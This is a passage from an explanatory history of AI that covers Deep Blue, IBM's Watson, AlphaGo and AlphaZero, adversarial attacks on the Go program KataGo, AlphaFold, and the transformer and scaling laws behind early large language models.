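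The version of Deep Blue that played Kasparov in 1997 had 480 chips that Hsu had designed for chess, attached to a 30-processor IBM computer. The main computer searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few. In *Deep Blue*, their own account of the machine, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report that it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match and peaked at 330 million. At the average speed, it could examine more than 20 billion positions in three minutes. Mac Hack examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, or about 29 a second, so Deep Blue was about four million times as fast.

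In three minutes Deep Blue looked about twelve half-moves ahead along all lines (a half-move is one player's turn). Searching every line equally would have wasted much of its speed, so it went much deeper where one side had few sensible choices. If a threat left only one good reply, for example, the program gave that line credit, and once the credit reached a limit it searched further there. The designers estimate that in one position from the match it could follow some lines for nearly forty half-moves. They copied this method from grandmasters, having noticed that they calculate furthest when one side has few sensible choices.

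The evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 patterns, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to patterns that depended on several conditions. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is usually stronger on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn of its own side in the way. If there was such a pawn but it could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had on an open file. The designers say that this detail was critical in the second game, which Deep Blue won.

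Dreyfus had expected that accumulating patterns in this way would slow a program down. In ordinary software it does, because each new pattern takes time to check and leaves less time for search. Deep Blue avoided the problem by checking patterns in the chip's circuits, so a richer evaluation took no longer than a simple one. The difficulty then was deciding how much each pattern was worth, and the team set most of the values by hand.

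They spent most of the year before the match on this work. The 1996 version had lost to Kasparov 4–2, and a smaller version had lost both games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who then became the team's consultant. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also prepared a library of about 4,000 opening positions. For positions outside this library, the program could draw on a database of 700,000 games by strong players, and it gave a small bonus to the moves those players had favoured.

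### The match and the odd move

Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½, with two wins, three draws and one loss. Simon's deadline for a computer champion had passed thirty years earlier.

The best-known incident came in the first game, when Deep Blue, in a poor position, made a sacrifice that seemed to have no point. According to *Thinking Machines*, a history of AI in the magazine Distillations, Kasparov was astonished because it looked like the kind of desperate play only a person would try. He suspected that IBM had a human player helping the machine. He was more worried by the other possibility, that the machine had come up with an idea of its own. Years later Murray Campbell, one of the designers, explained that the program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard against stalling had made it play a random one.

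Kasparov won that game anyway. Distillations suggests that his doubts contributed to the blunder that cost him the sixth game and the match. They may have, but he had also chosen an opening he seldom played. The incident is better evidence about observers than about Kasparov's nerves, because one of the strongest players in history, studying the machine's moves as closely as anyone could, mistook a fault for a sign of thought. The machine's strong play in the second game also looked like understanding, but its designers could trace part of it to an entry in a table about rooks.

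*Newsweek* had billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand", as Hoekenga (2007) notes in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis with the same title as the Dreyfus brothers' book. Some commentators compared the result to the moon landing, according to the Computer History Museum. IBM had hoped that the publicity would sell computers. The designers' own paper attributes the win to a combination of search, evaluation and databases, lists what they would have improved, and makes no claim about intelligence in general.

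Hoekenga quotes a 1989 remark in which Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays. He concluded that such a machine was impossible. Deep Blue could do neither of those things when it beat him eight years later.

### What chess did and did not show

Nearly everything in Deep Blue was designed for chess. The part of each chip that generated moves was an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board. The team couldn't add a new chess pattern to the evaluation without manufacturing new chips, let alone make the machine play another game.

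Little from Deep Blue carried over to the rest of AI. Minimax and alpha-beta work for many two-player games, but both are decades older than Deep Blue. The team learned something about running hundreds of processors at once, though it roughly estimated that the full machine reached only 8 to 12% of the ideal speed-up. Campbell told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today*, that machine learning had driven most of AI's progress since 1997. Deep Blue had used automatic methods to adjust its evaluation in only two places.

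Deep Blue won without anything like a master's way of seeing promising and threatening areas of the board, which Dreyfus had thought a program would need. It is a very clear example of what Papert had argued, that a machine need not work as a person does to get the same result. But it also supports Dreyfus's description of how people play. If Kasparov could nearly hold his own while considering perhaps a few hundred positions a move against Deep Blue's 20 billion, he was certainly not doing the same thing more slowly.

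Deep Blue still relied on human judgment of the board, some of it encoded as numbers. Grandmasters helped decide which patterns mattered and which openings suited the machine. In 1998, Kasparov tried "advanced chess", the kind of partnership between player and machine that Dreyfus had welcomed.

### Why IBM chose a quiz

IBM wanted another contest that the public would follow. In a presentation also called *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010), who led the project, listed "The Next Deep Blue" among its attractions, alongside uses for IBM's customers in business, law and health care. *Jeopardy!* suited both purposes. Its clues cover almost any subject and often involve puns. Contestants press a button for the right to respond, and lose the value of the clue if they are wrong, so they need to know how sure they are. (They must phrase the response as a question, which is easy for a program.)

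The existing technology was nowhere near good enough. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-week effort to adapt IBM's best question-answering program, which had taken four people six years to develop. The adapted program got 13% of the clues right. Matching a champion would require answering about 70% of the clues, with more than 80% of those answers correct, in about three seconds each.

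The team also could not solve the problem by writing down facts, as Lenat had tried to do with Cyc. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country", "maneuver" or "film", and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Existing databases could supply the answer directly for fewer than 2% of clues. So Watson mostly searched ordinary text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. The team stored all of this text on the machine, which had no internet connection during play.

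### From a clue to a press of the button

Watson's program was called DeepQA. One clue that Ferrucci and colleagues discuss, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," shows how the program's stages fit together.

The program starts with question analysis. It parses the sentence and looks for the word that stands for the answer, here "He", which indicates that the answer is a male person. It also extracts the relation in the clue, which is that somebody pardoned this person on a particular date. If a clue combines two clues, the program tries to separate them.

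Next, several search engines look for relevant text, and the program pulls out anything that might be an answer. It includes even unlikely candidates, because later steps cannot recover a right answer that is missing from the list. Watson usually produced several hundred candidates, and for 85% of questions the right answer was among the top 250. A quick check then reduces the list to about a hundred, which would still include both "Nixon" and "Ford".

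For each remaining candidate, the program searches again, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. One of the passages it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than fifty scoring programs then rate how well the evidence supports each candidate. One counts the words shared by the passage and the clue, giving more weight to rare words. Another looks for the longest similar sequences, such as the date. Neither can distinguish between the two men, because both names are in the same sentence. A third compares grammatical structure. The correct answer is the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon, so Ford's score drops.

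Other clues depend on different scorers. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, ordinary search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had written so much about a border dispute. Geographical data and more reliable passages favoured Argentina, the correct answer.

The program then merges answers that are different names for the same thing and combines hundreds of scores into a single ranking. The team ran Watson on old questions with known answers, and a learning program, rather than a hand-written rule, determined how much each score should count for each type of question. The combined scores also give a confidence, which is an estimate of the chance that the top answer is right.

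Last comes the decision to press the button. Suppose that the clue is worth $1,000 and the confidence is 0.85. On average, answering would gain

0.85 × $1,000 − 0.15 × $1,000 = $700.

At a confidence of 0.4, the same calculation gives an expected loss of $200. The right decision also depends on the scores and how much of the game is left, because a player far behind should take risks that a leader should avoid. Watson therefore didn't press the buzzer every time its confidence exceeded one half.

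Watson took two hours to answer a question on one processor. The team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

### The quiz match

The match was played on 14 January 2011 and aired a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600. Jennings had once won 74 games in a row, and Rutter had beaten Jennings in 2005.

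Watson's winning margin exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Contestants may not press the button until the host has finished reading the clue, and anyone who presses early has to wait half a second before trying again. People therefore time their press by listening to the host. Watson received the clue as text and got an electronic signal when the buttons became active. If it had its answer by then, it could press almost at once, without guessing when to press.

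During his winning streak, Jennings had to compete for the button, and he answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. In 2010, with no competition for the button, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted 70% of clues. Watson improved before the match, but these figures do not suggest that it knew far more than Jennings did. Much of its winning margin probably came from winning the button. Betting also affected the totals, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand that one or two games would say little about how well a system answers questions.

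IBM and the show's producers also agreed to spare Watson clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain. In one clue of the second kind, players have to read the word "Vain" as two postal abbreviations, for Virginia and Indiana. A contestant new to this puzzle can solve it after one sentence of instruction, but Watson's builders would have had to write a new component.

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, when every contestant must answer. The category was U.S. cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto. Category titles on the show are often jokes, so the team had not programmed Watson to treat them as strict requirements. Watson's confidence in its answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

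Ferrucci (2013) later summarized the headlines as reporting that a computer had answered a broad range of questions in ordinary language better than human experts. The 2010 paper had more cautiously suggested that, although Deep Blue might have settled the problem of computer chess, success at *Jeopardy!* would not settle question answering.

Watson's win, like Deep Blue's, is weak evidence about how people think. The program picked Nixon over Ford by matching the clue to a sentence someone had already written, and it needed no account of what a pardon is or why a president might grant one. It also compared a hundred candidate answers, which people seldom do. Still, Dreyfus had listed riddles among the things no digital computer could do, and some *Jeopardy!* clues are riddles. The answer to one is a pair of rhyming words for where Pelé stores his ball ("soccer locker"). DeepQA was built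 to split such a clue into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Dreyfus's claim was too strong, at least for riddles whose form a programmer can anticipate.

### Watson in medicine

IBM had some reason to think DeepQA would be useful outside *Jeopardy!*. Its betting strategy and its handling of puzzles were specific to the quiz, but its method of collecting and weighing evidence was not. Ferrucci and colleagues tested it on questions from a research competition run by the US government, which are worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2010 the unchanged program got 51% of them right. After the team added some components and retrained the ranking on questions of the new kind, it got 67%. IBM's older program, which was designed for the competition, had scored under 50%.

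Soon after the match, IBM announced that it would apply Watson to medicine. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) describes the hope that a machine with access to all the textbooks, journals and patient records would diagnose and treat disease better than any human doctor.

The largest early project was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began work with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise on leukemia and other cancers. By 2016 the project had cost about $62 million, according to auditors for the University of Texas, and doctors were still not using the system to treat patients. The hospital had meanwhile switched to new medical records software, and nobody had connected Watson to it.

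IBM did sell another product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that they had trained it largely on a small number of invented patients, and that it had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Its advice thus reflected the preferences of a few experts, much as MYCIN's had in the 1970s. Fjelland notes that IBM's medical work ended up producing a set of assistants for routine tasks.

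IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies with health data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of Watson Health's data and analysis business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a little over $1 billion, according to press reports.

Medicine lacked several things that had made *Jeopardy!* manageable for Watson. Every clue on the show has one agreed answer, usually stated somewhere in print, and the team could train and test the program on many thousands of old clues. The best treatment for a particular cancer patient is often disputed, may not appear in any document, and changes as new trials report. The show's writers also supplied a clear question, whereas in medicine someone must first decide which facts matter among the notes, abbreviations and test results scattered through a patient's record.

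## How did AlphaGo win without being given rules for good play?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess almost nineteen years earlier. Grandmasters had helped IBM put their judgment of chess positions into numbers, but nobody had found a way to do this well enough for Go. DeepMind instead had neural networks learn to judge positions from examples and practice.

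### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an opposing group captures it.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the number of legal moves as about 35 in a typical chess position and 250 in a typical Go position. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, which makes roughly 10¹²³ possible games of chess and 10³⁶⁰ of Go. How far ahead a program can look matters more in practice. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, the 20 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes would cover about thirteen half-moves in chess but fewer than nine in Go,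 where a single fight can last much longer.

A short search is still useful if the program can estimate who is ahead when the search stops. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a usable first approximation, but in Go all stones are alike, and the value of each depends on other stones, even some on the far side of the board. Fjelland notes that expert players often relied on intuition and could say only that a position had "good shape". A programmer who interviewed them, as MYCIN's builders had interviewed physicians, would have learned few rules to put into a program.

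The best earlier Go programs got around this with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, they quickly played many partly random games from it to the end and counted how many each side won. This method brought them to the level of a strong amateur.

### Learning from pictures and video games

Two successes with neural networks had made learned judgment look possible. The first came in 2012 in the ImageNet contest, in which programs labeled photographs using a thousand categories. A program could offer five labels for each picture and was marked wrong only if none was correct. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that was wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

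Most earlier systems used visual features that people had designed, but the Toronto network learned its own through backpropagation. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained on about a million pictures, according to *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). It also used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture, so a network that learns to detect a circle in one corner can detect one in any other. Convolution is useful in Go too, because the same local patterns occur all over the board. Sutskever later worked on AlphaGo.

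The ImageNet pictures came with correct labels, but nobody can label every move in a game as right or wrong. DeepMind's Atari program, described in *Nature* in 2015, used reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The Atari program's input was the screen pixels and the score. Its network estimated how many points would eventually follow each joystick action. After acting, the program compared this estimate with the points it had just received plus its new estimate for the rest of the game, and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference.

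DeepMind used the same settings for 49 games, though it trained a separate network on each. The program got at least three quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points.

A widely seen video shows the program playing *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The caption says the program "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. Marcus thought this gave it too much credit. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a more efficient successor on altered versions of the game, and it failed when they changed the paddle's height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems had not learned what a wall or a paddle is. The tests support him, although training on only one layout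 doesn't reward a program for learning anything that would still work if the layout changed.

### AlphaGo's two networks

A Go program has to decide which moves are worth considering and who is winning. AlphaGo had a network for each.

The policy network takes the board as a 19-by-19 image and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions, it predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. Nobody told it which shapes were good, but programmers did choose some information about each position to calculate and include in its input. This helped only a little, since the network still predicted 55.7% of moves when Silver and colleagues gave it only the stones and the recent moves.

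A network trained this way imitates people, including their mistakes. DeepMind then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made every move the copy had chosen slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. This signal is crude because a lost game may contain many good moves, but over enough games, good moves appear more often in wins. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

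The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could lower its error by recognising the game without judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play itself, and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. These are nearly equal, so the network must have learned something that also applied to new positions.

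### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, and built up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each simulation it starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took the move, where −1 is a loss for the player whose turn it is and +1 is a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, and n is the number of those that took this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P and shrinks as the program tries them.

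Suppose that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have continued from a position. Of these, 79 took move A, 4 took move B, and the rest took other moves with lower totals.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, Q | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy network's probability, P | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Simulations so far, n | 79 | 4 |
| Bonus | 0.5 × 10 / 80 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.30 |

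The program tries B next, even though A has the higher average. If this simulation scores −0.15, B's average falls to 0.05 and its total to about 0.22, so the program goes back to A. If it scores 0.60, B's average rises to 0.20 and its total to about 0.37, and the program tries B again. A move to which the policy network gave a low probability can still be chosen this way if its simulations keep scoring well.

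When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores it with the value network and also by playing the game out to the end with a much simpler policy, which takes 2 microseconds a move instead of 3 milliseconds. It averages the two scores and uses the result to update Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo could beat every other Go program using the value network alone, but that averaging the two scores worked better.

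AlphaGo took P from the network trained to imitate people, although the version trained by playing against itself was the stronger player. The imitation network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one.

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start before, and people had expected it to take at least another decade. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, which Silver and colleagues thought was perhaps closer to how people play. Dreyfus had argued that a digital computer could count out moves but not zero in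 on the promising ones. AlphaGo's policy network did at least part of this by picking out promising moves, though the program still had to calculate far more than any person could.

### The match with Lee Sedol

Lee was a much stronger player than Fan Hui, and he expected to win easily. He lost the first three games. In the second, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, who almost all agreed that no human would play it. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move convinced him that it was "creative."

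AlphaGo chose move 37 through its ordinary search, whereas the odd move that had alarmed Kasparov was the result of a fault. The search selected move 37 even though AlphaGo's knowledge of human play indicated that a person was very unlikely to play it, so the program was doing more than copying people. One of its engineers nevertheless called it "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, basically agrees.

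Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's in the centre, was one that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded badly, but its estimates still showed it ahead until about move 87, when they dropped sharply. It then played several pointless moves and eventually resigned. AlphaGo won the fifth game, but the fourth was an early sign that a program of this kind could badly misjudge an unusual position.

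### Removing the human games

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it started with random play. It had a single network with two outputs, one for the probabilities of moves and one for the likely winner. Unlike the earlier version, it did not play games out to the end to judge a position.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training, which later Go programs also use. The program plays against itself and searches before each move. Training then pushes the network's first output towards the moves the search favoured, and its second towards the result of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests unaided, so the network improves by copying it. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

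After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, whereas the earlier version had used 48. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better but lost to the one trained through self-play.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

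| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91% of games | 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | 30 hours (the version that beat Lee) |

The training times look short because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

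AlphaZero was far more general than Deep Blue because the same learning method worked for different games. But DeepMind had to supply the rules of each game and train a new network for each from scratch, and the network that played chess could not play Go.

### Tacit knowledge on a closed board

No one wrote down the judgments in AlphaGo Zero's network or could have listed them by looking at its weights. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that AlphaGo showed computers can handle tacit knowledge. He adds that this is tacit knowledge of an idealised world, very different from the one people live in.

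The rules of Go never change, and each game ends in a win or a loss. A program can practise on a perfect copy of the game millions of times. Everything that affects the result is on the board's 361 points. AlphaGo had to learn which features of the board mattered, but it never had to discover that something outside the board mattered, like the jockey's quarrel or the horse's allergy in Dreyfus's horse-racing example.

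AlphaGo's win, like Deep Blue's, did not contradict Dreyfus's classification. But the value network was a working substitute for the sense of the whole board that he had thought programs lacked, and DeepMind trained it on an ordinary digital computer with no body.

### Weak play that beats a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues found a serious flaw in the substitute by training a program to beat KataGo, a free Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their program played thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

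Their first attacker won on a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers prevented KataGo from doing this, a new attacker got it to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

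This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Others have beaten several more of the strongest Go programs in the same way, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site.

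Ordinary good play is far weaker than this. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, won a three-game series against the AI engine KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But he needed a head start of two stones. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the head start at about 17 points and noted that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

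KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a summary of the later research. Rings of this kind seldom arise when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns from other fights doesn't transfer well enough. An amateur only needs to count the empty points next to the ring, as for any other group. The network's judgment was superhuman in positions like those it had practised on, but it had not learned a version of this simple idea that worked for rings.

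### How well defences have worked

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

KataGo's May 2024 network had trained on many such positions, but an attacker that used a larger, longer ring beat it in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

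For the second defence, in each of nine rounds the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all but the last of these attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as that KataGo, used yet another form of the ring and won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move.

For the third defence, the researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, so it might fail to recognise a large ring as a whole. The transformer program lost to the same kind of attack.

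The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and attackers now need more computing power and win less often. But the defended programs had mostly learned to handle the particular rings they had encountered. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. KataGo gained stronger networks in March and April 2026, but greater strength in ordinary games is little evidence of whether a newly trained attacker could beat them.

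This comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because no human champion has had to play thousands of games against an opponent that only looks for weaknesses. But a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, while KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

### AlphaFold

Learned networks like these have also been useful outside games, and DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Researchers had tried for about fifty years to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone.

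Every two years, teams test their methods in a contest called CASP, where they predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the protein chain is close to its correct position. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold got a median score of 92.4. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

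Like AlphaGo, AlphaFold uses deep neural networks, but it doesn't play against itself or search a tree of moves. It learned mainly from well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured. For each new protein, it also compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Parts of the chain that touch often change together during evolution, so these comparisons contain clues about the shape.

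AlphaFold is stronger evidence than AlphaGo against the view that such learning works only in games, because proteins are part of the real world. Still, its task had some of the same advantages as Go. The input was a well-defined sequence, decades of laboratory work had supplied correct answers, and anyone could measure a prediction's error. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives or no fixed shape, and it doesn't show how a protein folds. DeepMind also had to design a network specifically for proteins, quite unlike AlphaGo's.

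## How did language models make one system do many tasks?

DeepMind had needed a new network for each board game and another for proteins. From about 2020, a single language model could translate, answer quiz questions, write short articles and do simple arithmetic without being trained separately for each one. The first large language models matched experts at few tasks, but their range impressed people who had previously seen Deep Blue and AlphaGo each master a single game. The "general" in AGI refers to breadth, so these models were more direct evidence about AGI than another system that excelled at one game would have been.

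### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Baker's speech program of the 1970s also relied on the probability of the next word, but based it on only the previous word. GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, could use about 2,000 previous tokens.

Training needs no human labels, because the text contains the right answer, which is the next token. The network's error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0, and one of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over billions of tokens. To make the trained network write, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

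A network can lower its loss a good deal by learning which words often occur together, as "York" follows "New", but lowering it further takes other knowledge. Suppose a story has Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box in the pen, and continues, "To get it out, the child climbed over the". To give "bars" a higher probability than "cap", the network has to connect this pen with playpens. Similarly, knowing some geography helps it continue "The capital of Norway is", and knowing some arithmetic helps with "37 + 45 =". Because people write about almost everything, training a network to predict the next word rewards a little knowledge of almost everything. The network may not acquire that knowledge as a person would, since memorising common sums also lowers the loss.

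### Attention

Until 2017, most networks for language read one word at a time and kept a running summary. The summary had to retain information from early words through every later step, and a computer could not process the whole passage at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design built for translation that removed both problems.

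In a transformer, each word can draw directly on any other through a calculation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its query, key and value. To score one word against another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key entry by entry, adds up the results and scales down the total. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values.

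Suppose the text is "The toy box was in the pen", and the query for "pen" gives scores of 2 for "toy", 1 for "box" and 0 for "was". (The other words are left out to keep the sum short.) The network raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

e² + e¹ + e⁰ = 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11

The weights are therefore 0.67 for "toy", 0.24 for "box" and 0.09 for "was". The numbers that represent "pen" now contain a lot of information from "toy", and later layers can use it to favour the meaning "playpen". In a spy story, other words would get the large weights. The network learns to produce queries and keys as it learns everything else, by lowering its loss, so nobody has to write rules about which words matter to which.

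A transformer does this many times over. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 sets of queries, keys and values. When a transformer is trained to predict text, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the network can train on every token of a passage at once without access to the ones it must predict. This suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model on eight of these processors in three and a half days, and it translated English into German better than any earlier system.

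### The scaling laws

Because transformers were so quick to train, researchers could ask what would happen if they made them much larger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When the network had plenty of data and training time, its loss L depended on the number of parameters N according to

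L = (C / N)^0.076,

where C is a constant. If N doubles, the loss is multiplied by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so it falls by about 5%. A loss of 3.00 would become 2.85, which means that the typical probability of the right token rises from 5.0% to 5.8%. That is a small gain, but after ten doublings the network has about a thousand times as many parameters, the loss is 1.77 and the typical probability is 17%.

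The formula let a company estimate how much a larger network would improve before paying to train it. But it predicts only loss, and can't be used to work out how low the loss must be before a network can add three-digit numbers. It is also not a law of nature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such formulas as descriptions only of the range that researchers have measured.

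Later work soon revised the advice that came with it. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a company with ten times as much computing power should make its network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, which means about 3.2 times each. Their formula is

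L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no network can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss from too few parameters and the loss from too little text. To test the formula, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher. The comparison of the two models below uses the constants that Pearce and Song (2024) list for the formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

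| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests at a quarter of the size. By this formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters alone would lower its loss by about 1%, because most of the remaining loss is in the floor. Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to Kaplan's group studying fairly small networks and leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which make up a large share of a small network.

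### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI, where most of Kaplan's group worked, followed the first version of the law when it built GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as earlier models of its type, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's standard, it was far too large for that amount of text.

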